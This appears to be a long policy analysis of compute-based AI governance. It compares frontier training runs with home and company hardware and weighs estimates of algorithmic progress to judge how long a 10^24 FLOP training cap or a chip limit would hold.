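A hardware limit can spare ordinary computing only if there is a gap in computing power between ordinary machines and the ones a government wants to stop. Researchers can estimate that gap far better than they can estimate how much computing power makes AI dangerous, but the estimate depends heavily on which machines count as ordinary.

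### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

The largest known training run of 2025 produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Completing that many chip-hours in 100 days would take about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI based its estimates on public statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague.

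The evidence for 2026 is thinner because the leading companies disclose little about how they train. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a leading 2026 model took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. He thinks it is probably Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. He explained the calculation in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*. A training run drawing 300 megawatts can use about 200,000 H100s, which together can perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Running them for three months at 40 per cent of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

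Nesov's calculation estimates what a company could have done with the hardware it probably had, not what it actually did. The long-run trend suggests a somewhat higher figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and five times Grok 4's compute would be 2.5 × 10^27. An error of a factor of two or three in either direction would not change the comparisons that follow.

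### A home computer, a company cluster and a commercial service

Suppose each kind of hardware trains a model for 100 days at half its peak speed. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would complete 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, based on the peak speed Byrnes quotes. A company with 16 H100s, MIRI's cluster limit, would complete 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Commercial services vary widely in size. A common unit is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet amounted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI based this estimate on the electrical capacity that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving about a billion users. If that split still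 held in December, some 870,000 H100-equivalents were being used to serve customers.

| Hardware | FLOP in 100 days | Grok 4 (2025) as a multiple | Nesov's 2026 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 4090 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Company cluster of 16 H100s | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3,700 | 9,500 |
| One rack of 72 GB200 chips | 1.6 × 10^24 | 320 | 830 |
| The half of OpenAI's fleet that served customers | 7.4 × 10^27 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

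The gaming card can do low-precision arithmetic several times faster than Byrnes's figure, but even then the ratio would be in the hundreds of thousands. The figure for OpenAI's service is generous, because chips serving customers spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and seldom reach half of peak. Counting chips avoids this problem and gives a similar result. The 200,000 H100s in Nesov's estimate are less than a quarter of the number OpenAI used to serve its customers.

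A government could set a training cap anywhere in the nearly four orders of magnitude between a company's own cluster and the frontier without affecting ordinary office computing. A hardware limit high enough to spare the large AI services would also allow frontier training, which uses the same chips in smaller numbers. Even one rack bought to answer customers' questions could, if used for training, pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's proposed ban in about nine weeks.

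The same buildings can also be used for training and for serving models, and a rental contract is enough to switch a site from one to the other. xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus site in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which was looking for capacity to meet demand for its models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site.

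Frontier training is also a small part of what the world's AI chips do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers, the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and models for biology and robotics. A training run on 200,000 H100s would have used about 1 per cent of the chips sold. Frontier development as a whole uses a larger share, because it includes experiments as well as final training runs, and experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Still, a freeze on all new AI data centres, such as the one in the Senate moratorium bill, would mostly affect other work.

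### Why running a model takes so few chips

Training must process trillions of tokens in a few months, which requires a very large number of chips working together. Running the finished model takes much less computing power. The chips must hold the parameters in memory, but if there are few users, they don't need to do the arithmetic quickly.

Memory therefore sets the minimum. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits each. One of Nesov's critics in the same discussion cites a size of 550 to 600 gigabytes, which would fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 have around 10 trillion parameters, which would fill 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. A single GB200 rack, with 13.4 terabytes, could hold such a model, but 16 H100s, with 1.28 terabytes, could not.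 An unregistered cluster under MIRI's draft could run a model like Kimi K2, but not the largest models.

Companies still prefer big installations because serving many users at once makes better use of the chips, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains using Kimi K2.6. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. If only one person is using the rack, almost all its capacity for arithmetic sits idle during that reading. More users can share the same pass through the parameters with little added time. By this calculation, with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, output keeps rising until about 870 people are using the rack at once, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

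Because of these economics, a government has a problem if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the run has ended. A cluster of 200,000 H100s can do about as much arithmetic as 1,100 GB200 racks. At 870 users per rack, that is enough for nearly a million simultaneous conversations with a model the size of Kimi K2.6. Confiscating the training cluster would not help much if someone had already copied the parameters, because one rack elsewhere would be enough to run them.

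### Letting a model work longer

Inference scaling means letting a trained model use more computation on each task. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or work on its own for hours as an agent. The computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens.

Nesov guesses that the 2026 model uses 1.3 trillion active parameters for each token, which at two operations per parameter takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP. A thousand-token answer then takes 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and a million-token task takes 2.6 × 10^18. The training run would use as much compute as 500 million of these million-token tasks. Longer tasks therefore use a comparable amount only when totaled across a whole service, and OpenAI spent a larger share of its compute on serving customers in 2025 than in 2024.

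Inference scaling weakens a cap on training compute because the cap doesn't count compute used at inference. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Reasoning models also get more reinforcement learning, so longer thinking can't explain the whole difference. The same ambiguity affects rankings of models by training compute. Epoch AI argued in a September 2025 newsletter that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

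For a limit on chips, inference scaling has the opposite effect. If the best results come from letting thousands of agents work for days, someone who has obtained a powerful model but owns only a few chips gets much less out of it than a company with a fleet. Long tasks are especially demanding because the model has to keep consulting a stored record of everything it has read and written. Epoch AI calculates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, which is typical of some agents' work, output drops to 500 million tokens a second.

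Newer chips are quickly relieving this bottleneck. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure comes from an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On average, each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. MIRI's cluster limit counts only arithmetic, so if it stayed at 16 H100-equivalents, people could run more agents below it with each new generation of chips.

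### How soon a gaming card catches up

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. The card cost under $2,500, and the models it could run matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in practical work may be longer.

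More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too big for a home computer. On Epoch AI's index, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. In October, the lag on cybersecurity tasks was six to seven months. Ahmad Osman, who promotes running AI on one's own hardware, predicted in a 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that the gaming card would match GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 was one of the largest open models of the time. If it was about four months behind the frontier, a home user would be nearly two years behind. This is one enthusiast's forecast, but it suggests that the 2025 result understates the lag for the biggest models of 2026.

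Even a two-year lag is short for a treaty meant to last decades. But this is a lag in running models, and home users depend on others to train them. In 100 days, the gaming PC in the table above could perform less than 4% of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring starts. Several of the small models in the comparison also learned from larger ones. DeepSeek made some by distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. A cap that stopped new frontier training would also stop the supply of stronger models to learn from. Small models might still improve through better methods, but they could no longer follow a year behind new frontier models.

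### Which gaps are growing

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Capacity to run agents, all chips | 4.6-fold | Latest year |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |
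| Speed of Nvidia's top gaming card | About 1.1-fold | 2022 to 2025 |

The last row compares Nvidia's ratings for the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, about 83 and 105 trillion operations per second. The 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and the 5090 has 32. All the other figures are from Epoch AI.

The gap between frontier training and home or office computing is growing. Cheaper chips do little to stop this, because frontier companies buy them too, in growing numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of more than 500 machines, attributed the growth in the leading ones to both more and better chips, and found that their hardware cost doubled every year. A small firm can buy better chips, but it can't double its budget every year.

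Nesov forecasts training runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. For comparison, a company might buy 16 H100-equivalents in 2026 and later replace them at the same cost, with price-performance improving by 49 per cent a year. A frontier training run would use 9,500 times as much compute as that company could supply in 2026, about 66,000 times as much in 2028 and 220,000 times as much in 2031.

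Existing data centres could support much larger runs than Nesov's 2026 estimate. The largest, Colossus 2, had reached about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, compared with 80,000 at the largest site in August 2024. If all its chips trained one model at half their peak speed, they would match the compute used to train Grok 4 in four days and exceed MIRI's cap in eleven minutes.

But the gap between a small firm's compute and a fixed threshold is shrinking. At the same rate of improvement, hardware equal to 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $68,000 after five years. Half a million dollars would by then buy enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days instead of two years. The price barrier that now keeps most people from owning such a cluster would largely disappear, so MIRI's draft would have to rely on registration and inspection. Better algorithms narrow the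 gap further by reducing the compute a given ability requires. The rising ceiling in Plan A of *AI 2040* would allow for growth at the frontier, but it would also let everyone below the frontier use more compute.

Leading developers can't increase their computing power faster than the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold a year, which is possible because it started with a small share of the world's chips. If the two leading developers held 20 per cent of the world's chips and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80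 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, and annual spending on AI hardware and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion.

Outsiders may find compute harder to get. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year, even though the chips offered more performance per dollar.

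These trends describe hardware, money and test scores, but a government would still need to know at what level danger begins. Byrnes's guess of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for brain-like AGI is an amount 16 H100s could perform in less than two days. The 10^31 FLOP in the worked example of Barnett and Besiroglu's method is 45 times Nesov's forecast for 2031. Every figure in the table is compatible with both numbers. The capabilities index comes closer to measuring what people fear, but it doesn't show where danger begins either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with 166 points, and at 14 points a year the best model would reach 180 about a year later. Nobody knows whether a model with 180 points could do AI research without people, or whether that would take 200.

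## Experiments on whether better algorithms depend on larger scale

How long a cap at 10^24 FLOP would hold depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Some recent experiments suggest that much of the measured progress would not have happened without bigger training runs. If so, a cap would hold longer than most estimates imply.

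### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10^20, the new method's gain is three. Multiplying a run's compute by the gain gives its effective compute. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as today's would match a run of 10^25 FLOP with today's methods.

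Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from models that developers have already released. Researchers collect each model's training compute, a measure of its capability and its release date, then trace how the least compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen over time. Epoch AI considers this evidence shaky because companies often keep their compute secret and benchmarks become too easy after a few years. The alternative is to train models with old and new methods side by side, which removes much of the guesswork, but academics can afford to do this only with tiny models.

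The measured contribution of better algorithms also depends on the performance target. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made better algorithms look less important, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. With a very hard target, the old methods might need almost unlimited compute, and algorithms would seem to explain nearly all the progress.

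### From threefold to 60-fold a year

The standard figure for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or by half every eight months, a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold over the period. MIRI's drafters used the threefold rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study, and says training compute grows about fivefold a year.

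Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also co-written by Ho, estimated about sixfold a year by its main method. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, gave much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. In an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most, it fell nearly 60-fold a year.

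Scher's individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest is so steep partly because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach its level, used a lot of compute for its score. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Scher found that the overall result holds without Grok 3, and his own best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter who called the method unreliable still agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall on the same measure over the following year.

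These studies measure somewhat different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, and his data end before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Newer models also use more inference compute, which the training figures leave out, and developers tune them more closely to popular benchmarks.

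Scher also measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers match a result that someone has already achieved. They can do this with little compute by distilling a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's abilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it concerns how much further the best developer could get with the same compute and no stronger model to copy.

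Under a cap, developers would first catch up with existing models and then move past them. The frontier models of 2026 would still exist, and developers could use them as teachers unless the agreement forbade distillation. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 20-fold a year, as Scher estimates, capped developers would match Grok 4 in about two years. Once they had caught up with the best existing model, they would progress at the slower frontier rate.

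Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that algorithmic progress across all training is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 and a caveat that the guess might change from day to day. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that Ho's 2024 method could overstate progress by as much as ninefold, because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude, and his model of AI research is more sensitive to this rate than to all its other inputs combined.

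### Training old and new networks side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They compared the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads a text one piece at a time. They trained both on web pages, using eight older Nvidia chips. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token.

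The team began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a network with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser, which decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text, and several other parts that researchers had improved over the years. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. If the individual gains had multiplied, a modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but when the team made all the changes together, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for inventions they had not tested, the estimated total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

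To look for the missing gains at larger scales, the team then trained each type of network at a range of sizes and plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes. If one method is always five times as efficient as another, their lines are parallel. A Transformer with early components and one with modern components gave nearly parallel lines. The LSTM's line was shallower, so the Transformer's advantage over it grew with compute. In the paper's first version, this advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts it at 28-fold at 10^17.

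The other improvement that grew with scale was correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on bigger models and little on more text. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using the DeepMind team's scaling law, which Barnett and Besiroglu also used. They did not test it experimentally. By their calculation, the gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

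To estimate the total gain, the team extended these curves to the size of leading training runs in later years. They have since revised the paper, and the new figures are lower at large scale:

| Gain over an LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer, smaller scale tested | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Modern Transformer, larger scale tested | 26 | 29 |
| Transformer, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
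| Early Transformer, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| All improvements, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share of the total (on a log scale) from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction | 89% | 88% |

The revision halved the total for 2023 but left the main conclusion almost unchanged. At 10^16 FLOP, the revised total is only about 20.

The first version also gave a total gain for 2017 to 2025, which was 21,400-fold for training runs that grew every year, as actual runs did. Forethought calculates that the gain would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The larger figure means that the compute needed halved about every 7 months, and the smaller one about every 13 months.

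Most of the difference comes from how efficiency is measured. Suppose developers had switched to the Transformer in 2017 and then changed only the size of their training runs. Compared with LSTMs, their models would have appeared to grow more efficient every year without any new invention, because the Transformer's lead grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers, which improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against a slightly simpler Transformer.

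### Weaknesses in the experiment

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results to about 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the way gains depend on scale might itself change with scale. In the revised paper's sensitivity tests, the total for 2023 varied between 485 and 35,860.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has tried to do the same for LSTMs. The authors acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed an older optimiser was much worse than the usual one for Transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap.

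Other work supports the result at moderate scale. Ho's team put the Transformer's gain at 60-fold, and a separate group estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. Both are close to the revised figure of 77 for 2017. Speech researchers also found in 2021 that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs. However, two earlier studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly altered the slope. The Transformer may be a rare exception, in which case we can infer little from it about future inventions.

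Mixture-of-experts models are the best evidence that other algorithmic gains also grow with scale. These Transformers save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credited them with a constant twofold gain, a figure taken from the literature. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

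Reinforcement learning is more important for current models, but there is much less evidence on it. A model learns from reinforcement only if it sometimes succeeds, so a model too small to ever succeed at a task can't learn it this way. Several studies have found that small models stop improving at a far lower level of performance than large ones. Epoch AI says that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Forethought thinks these methods probably work much better at larger scale, but says that nobody has conclusive evidence. The effect is hard to measure because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result, and because its main benefit may be on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

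### How much progress came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which is a serious omission. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most gains have come from better training text, including text written by other models, though he sees signs that new architectures and optimisers have recently begun to contribute more.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and a co-author named Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly documented way of building a model and one public collection of text. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Going from the 2019 model and data to those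 of 2025 gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. At Ho's rate of threefold a year, the total would have been more than 700-fold.

This is probably the best evidence on how fast progress has been at a small, fixed scale since the Transformer, because even the 2019 model was a Transformer. It fits the claim that small training runs have gained far less than large ones but doesn't prove it, because Patel and Han did no large runs for comparison. They give other reasons for their low figure. They left out text written by other models, and different data might have done better on a harder test, such as one on programming. They also think many inventions mattered mainly because they kept large runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

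Better data may even help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped small runs but hurt large ones. Patel and Han suspect the same, because a large model has the capacity to learn from nearly everything. Such an improvement would keep its full value under a low compute cap.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked at released models instead. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added only 7.5-fold. That supports the case for limiting compute. But the study also found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where a cap would keep everyone. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so developers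 working under the same FLOP cap could produce very different models.

Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter but doubts that either explains everything. It notes that models improved a lot in the preceding year although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger runs.

### Byrnes's breakdown, and a cheap copy of GPT-2

Byrnes, whose argument about brain-like AI would make most compute limits irrelevant, has also tried to separate the sources of progress in language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he sorts them into five kinds:

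- Core learning methods, such as network designs and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer itself, he thinks these have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.
- Methods that let a model handle long texts. He considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineering for particular chips. This can make a careless first version 20 times faster, but it has a ceiling, since no chip can be more than fully used.
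- Better data, including distillation.
- New abilities that efficiency figures don't capture, such as following instructions or reasoning at length.

Byrnes says he wrote this quickly and isn't an expert on the subject. As a check, he used nanochat, a small open-source project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. This split is a guess, but the roughly 600-fold total comes from the actual prices. Excluding hardware, the remaining 100-fold drop over seven years means the cost halved about every 13 months, the same as Forethought's figure for compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck,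 because the two figures cover different inventions.

Public contests to train a small model as fast as possible show that much of this kind of progress is engineering. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers compete to train a model of about GPT-2's quality, one record in 2024 came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a software library, which cut the time by about 9 per cent. Such gains take little effort to find, and no training cap would prevent them. But a cap measured in FLOP makes some of them irrelevant, because a developer who finishes the same 10^24 operations sooner saves time and money without getting a better model.

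### A ten-year cap at 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect and stays the same for ten years. The calculation for the two halving times is:

- Every 8 months: 120 ÷ 8 = 15 halvings, and 2^15 is about 33,000. The cap ends up worth about 3 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods of the first year.
- Every 13 months: 120 ÷ 13 = 9.2 halvings, and 2^9.2 is about 600. The cap ends up worth about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

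In the slower case, the best legal model after ten years would roughly match Grok 4. In the faster case, it would correspond to a training run somewhat larger than the one Nesov forecasts for 2028. The table shows other rates.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Worth of the cap after ten years (FLOP) | Years until a legal run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, core learning methods only | 1.4 × 10^25 | 24 |
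| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 | 14 |
| 1.9-fold | Halving every 13 months | 6 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 2.8-fold | Halving every 8 months | 3 × 10^28 | 6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^34 | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | Scher's higher figure | 6 × 10^41 | 1.5 |

The ten-year figures in the last two rows can't be taken literally, because the rates behind them come from short periods in which developers had ever stronger models to learn from and ever more compute for experiments. The last column is more informative. If progress close to tenfold a year continued for only three years after a cap took effect, the cap would no longer keep developers below the 2025 frontier.

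The 13-month rate has a different problem. It describes runs of 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and most of the gain behind it comes from the Transformer. Without the Transformer, the first version's figures give a gain of about 25-fold over eight years at the largest scale (21,400 ÷ 846, where 846 is the early Transformer's share). At that rate, the compute needed halves every 21 months, and after ten years a run at the cap would match a run of only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP using the original algorithms. But another discovery as important as the Transformer could remove most of the cap's effect at once. In the revised paper, the Transformer's gain is 352-fold at 2023 compute, more than half the 600-fold gain that the 13-month rate predicts for the decade.

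Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on scale make better algorithms harder to find as well as less useful, because a method that will be hundreds of times better in a large run may look unremarkable in a small one. This is plausible, but MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP still allows large experiments. Google's researchers introduced the Transformer with runs of around 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the cap and a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. The cap would hide only methods whose advantage appears above 10^24 FLOP, and there is no good evidence on how many of those exist.

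### Forethought's two inferences for policy

Forethought infers that a fixed cap would hold up better than its supporters fear. MIRI's draft assumes that efficiency triples every year, which is one reason it also proposes banning much AI research. If a large part of that rate came from growing training runs, it would fall once the runs stopped growing, and the case for a research ban would be weaker. The direction of this inference seems right for progress in methods, but the inference is much less secure for data and reinforcement learning, which have driven most of the recent gains. A government that relied on it would be betting that nobody finds another advance as important as the Transformer in training runs below 10^24 FLOP.

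Forethought also expects plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress, as Plan A of *AI 2040* does with its rising ceiling, to work less well than their designers hope. Suppose that a new method's advantage grew with compute as the Transformer's did between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. Over Plan A's millionfold increase in compute, that advantage would grow about a hundredfold without any further research. The method would also become harder to overlook. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that somebody would soon notice.

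Lifting a fixed cap would have a similar effect. A method that gave a threefold gain under the cap might give a hundredfold gain in the much larger runs allowed afterwards, and developers would have had years to collect such methods. Nobody could measure the jump beforehand, because the cap would forbid the necessary experiments.

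## Models of how much a hardware limit would slow AI research

Unlike a training cap, a limit on the number of chips also restricts how many experiments researchers can run. Extra compute drives AI progress by letting developers train larger models with existing methods and test more ideas, a few of which become better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

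Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimates that AI progress would slow to about a quarter of its original speed if compute stopped growing. He assumes that half of progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. The first half would be lost. He thinks about half of the progress in methods, perhaps a bit more, also depends on growing hardware, so that would be lost too.

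The even split between compute and methods is roughly right. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, methods supply 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and half of that is 20 per cent. If methods instead improve tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the result is 29 per cent. The weaker part of the estimate is the guess about how much improvements in methods depend on hardware. Several growth models estimate this dependence.

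### From research compute to the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for AI research also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a link between the two trends from a pair of equations:

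Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of growth and describes how experiment compute, E, produces ideas. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The derivation then takes four steps:

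1. Dividing the ideas equation by A shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.
2. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Any faster and A^β would outgrow E^λ, which would slow it down again. Any slower and the opposite would happen.
3. The time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute.
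4. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow equally fast. The growth rate of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of compute.

Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

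To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute, so plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation across 30 data points. This rose to 95 per cent after they corrected for the Llama models all being trained on the same amount of text, regardless of size.

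This is encouraging but modest evidence. The team inferred some of the time horizons from other benchmarks, measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does, and saw the line flatten somewhat for the largest models.

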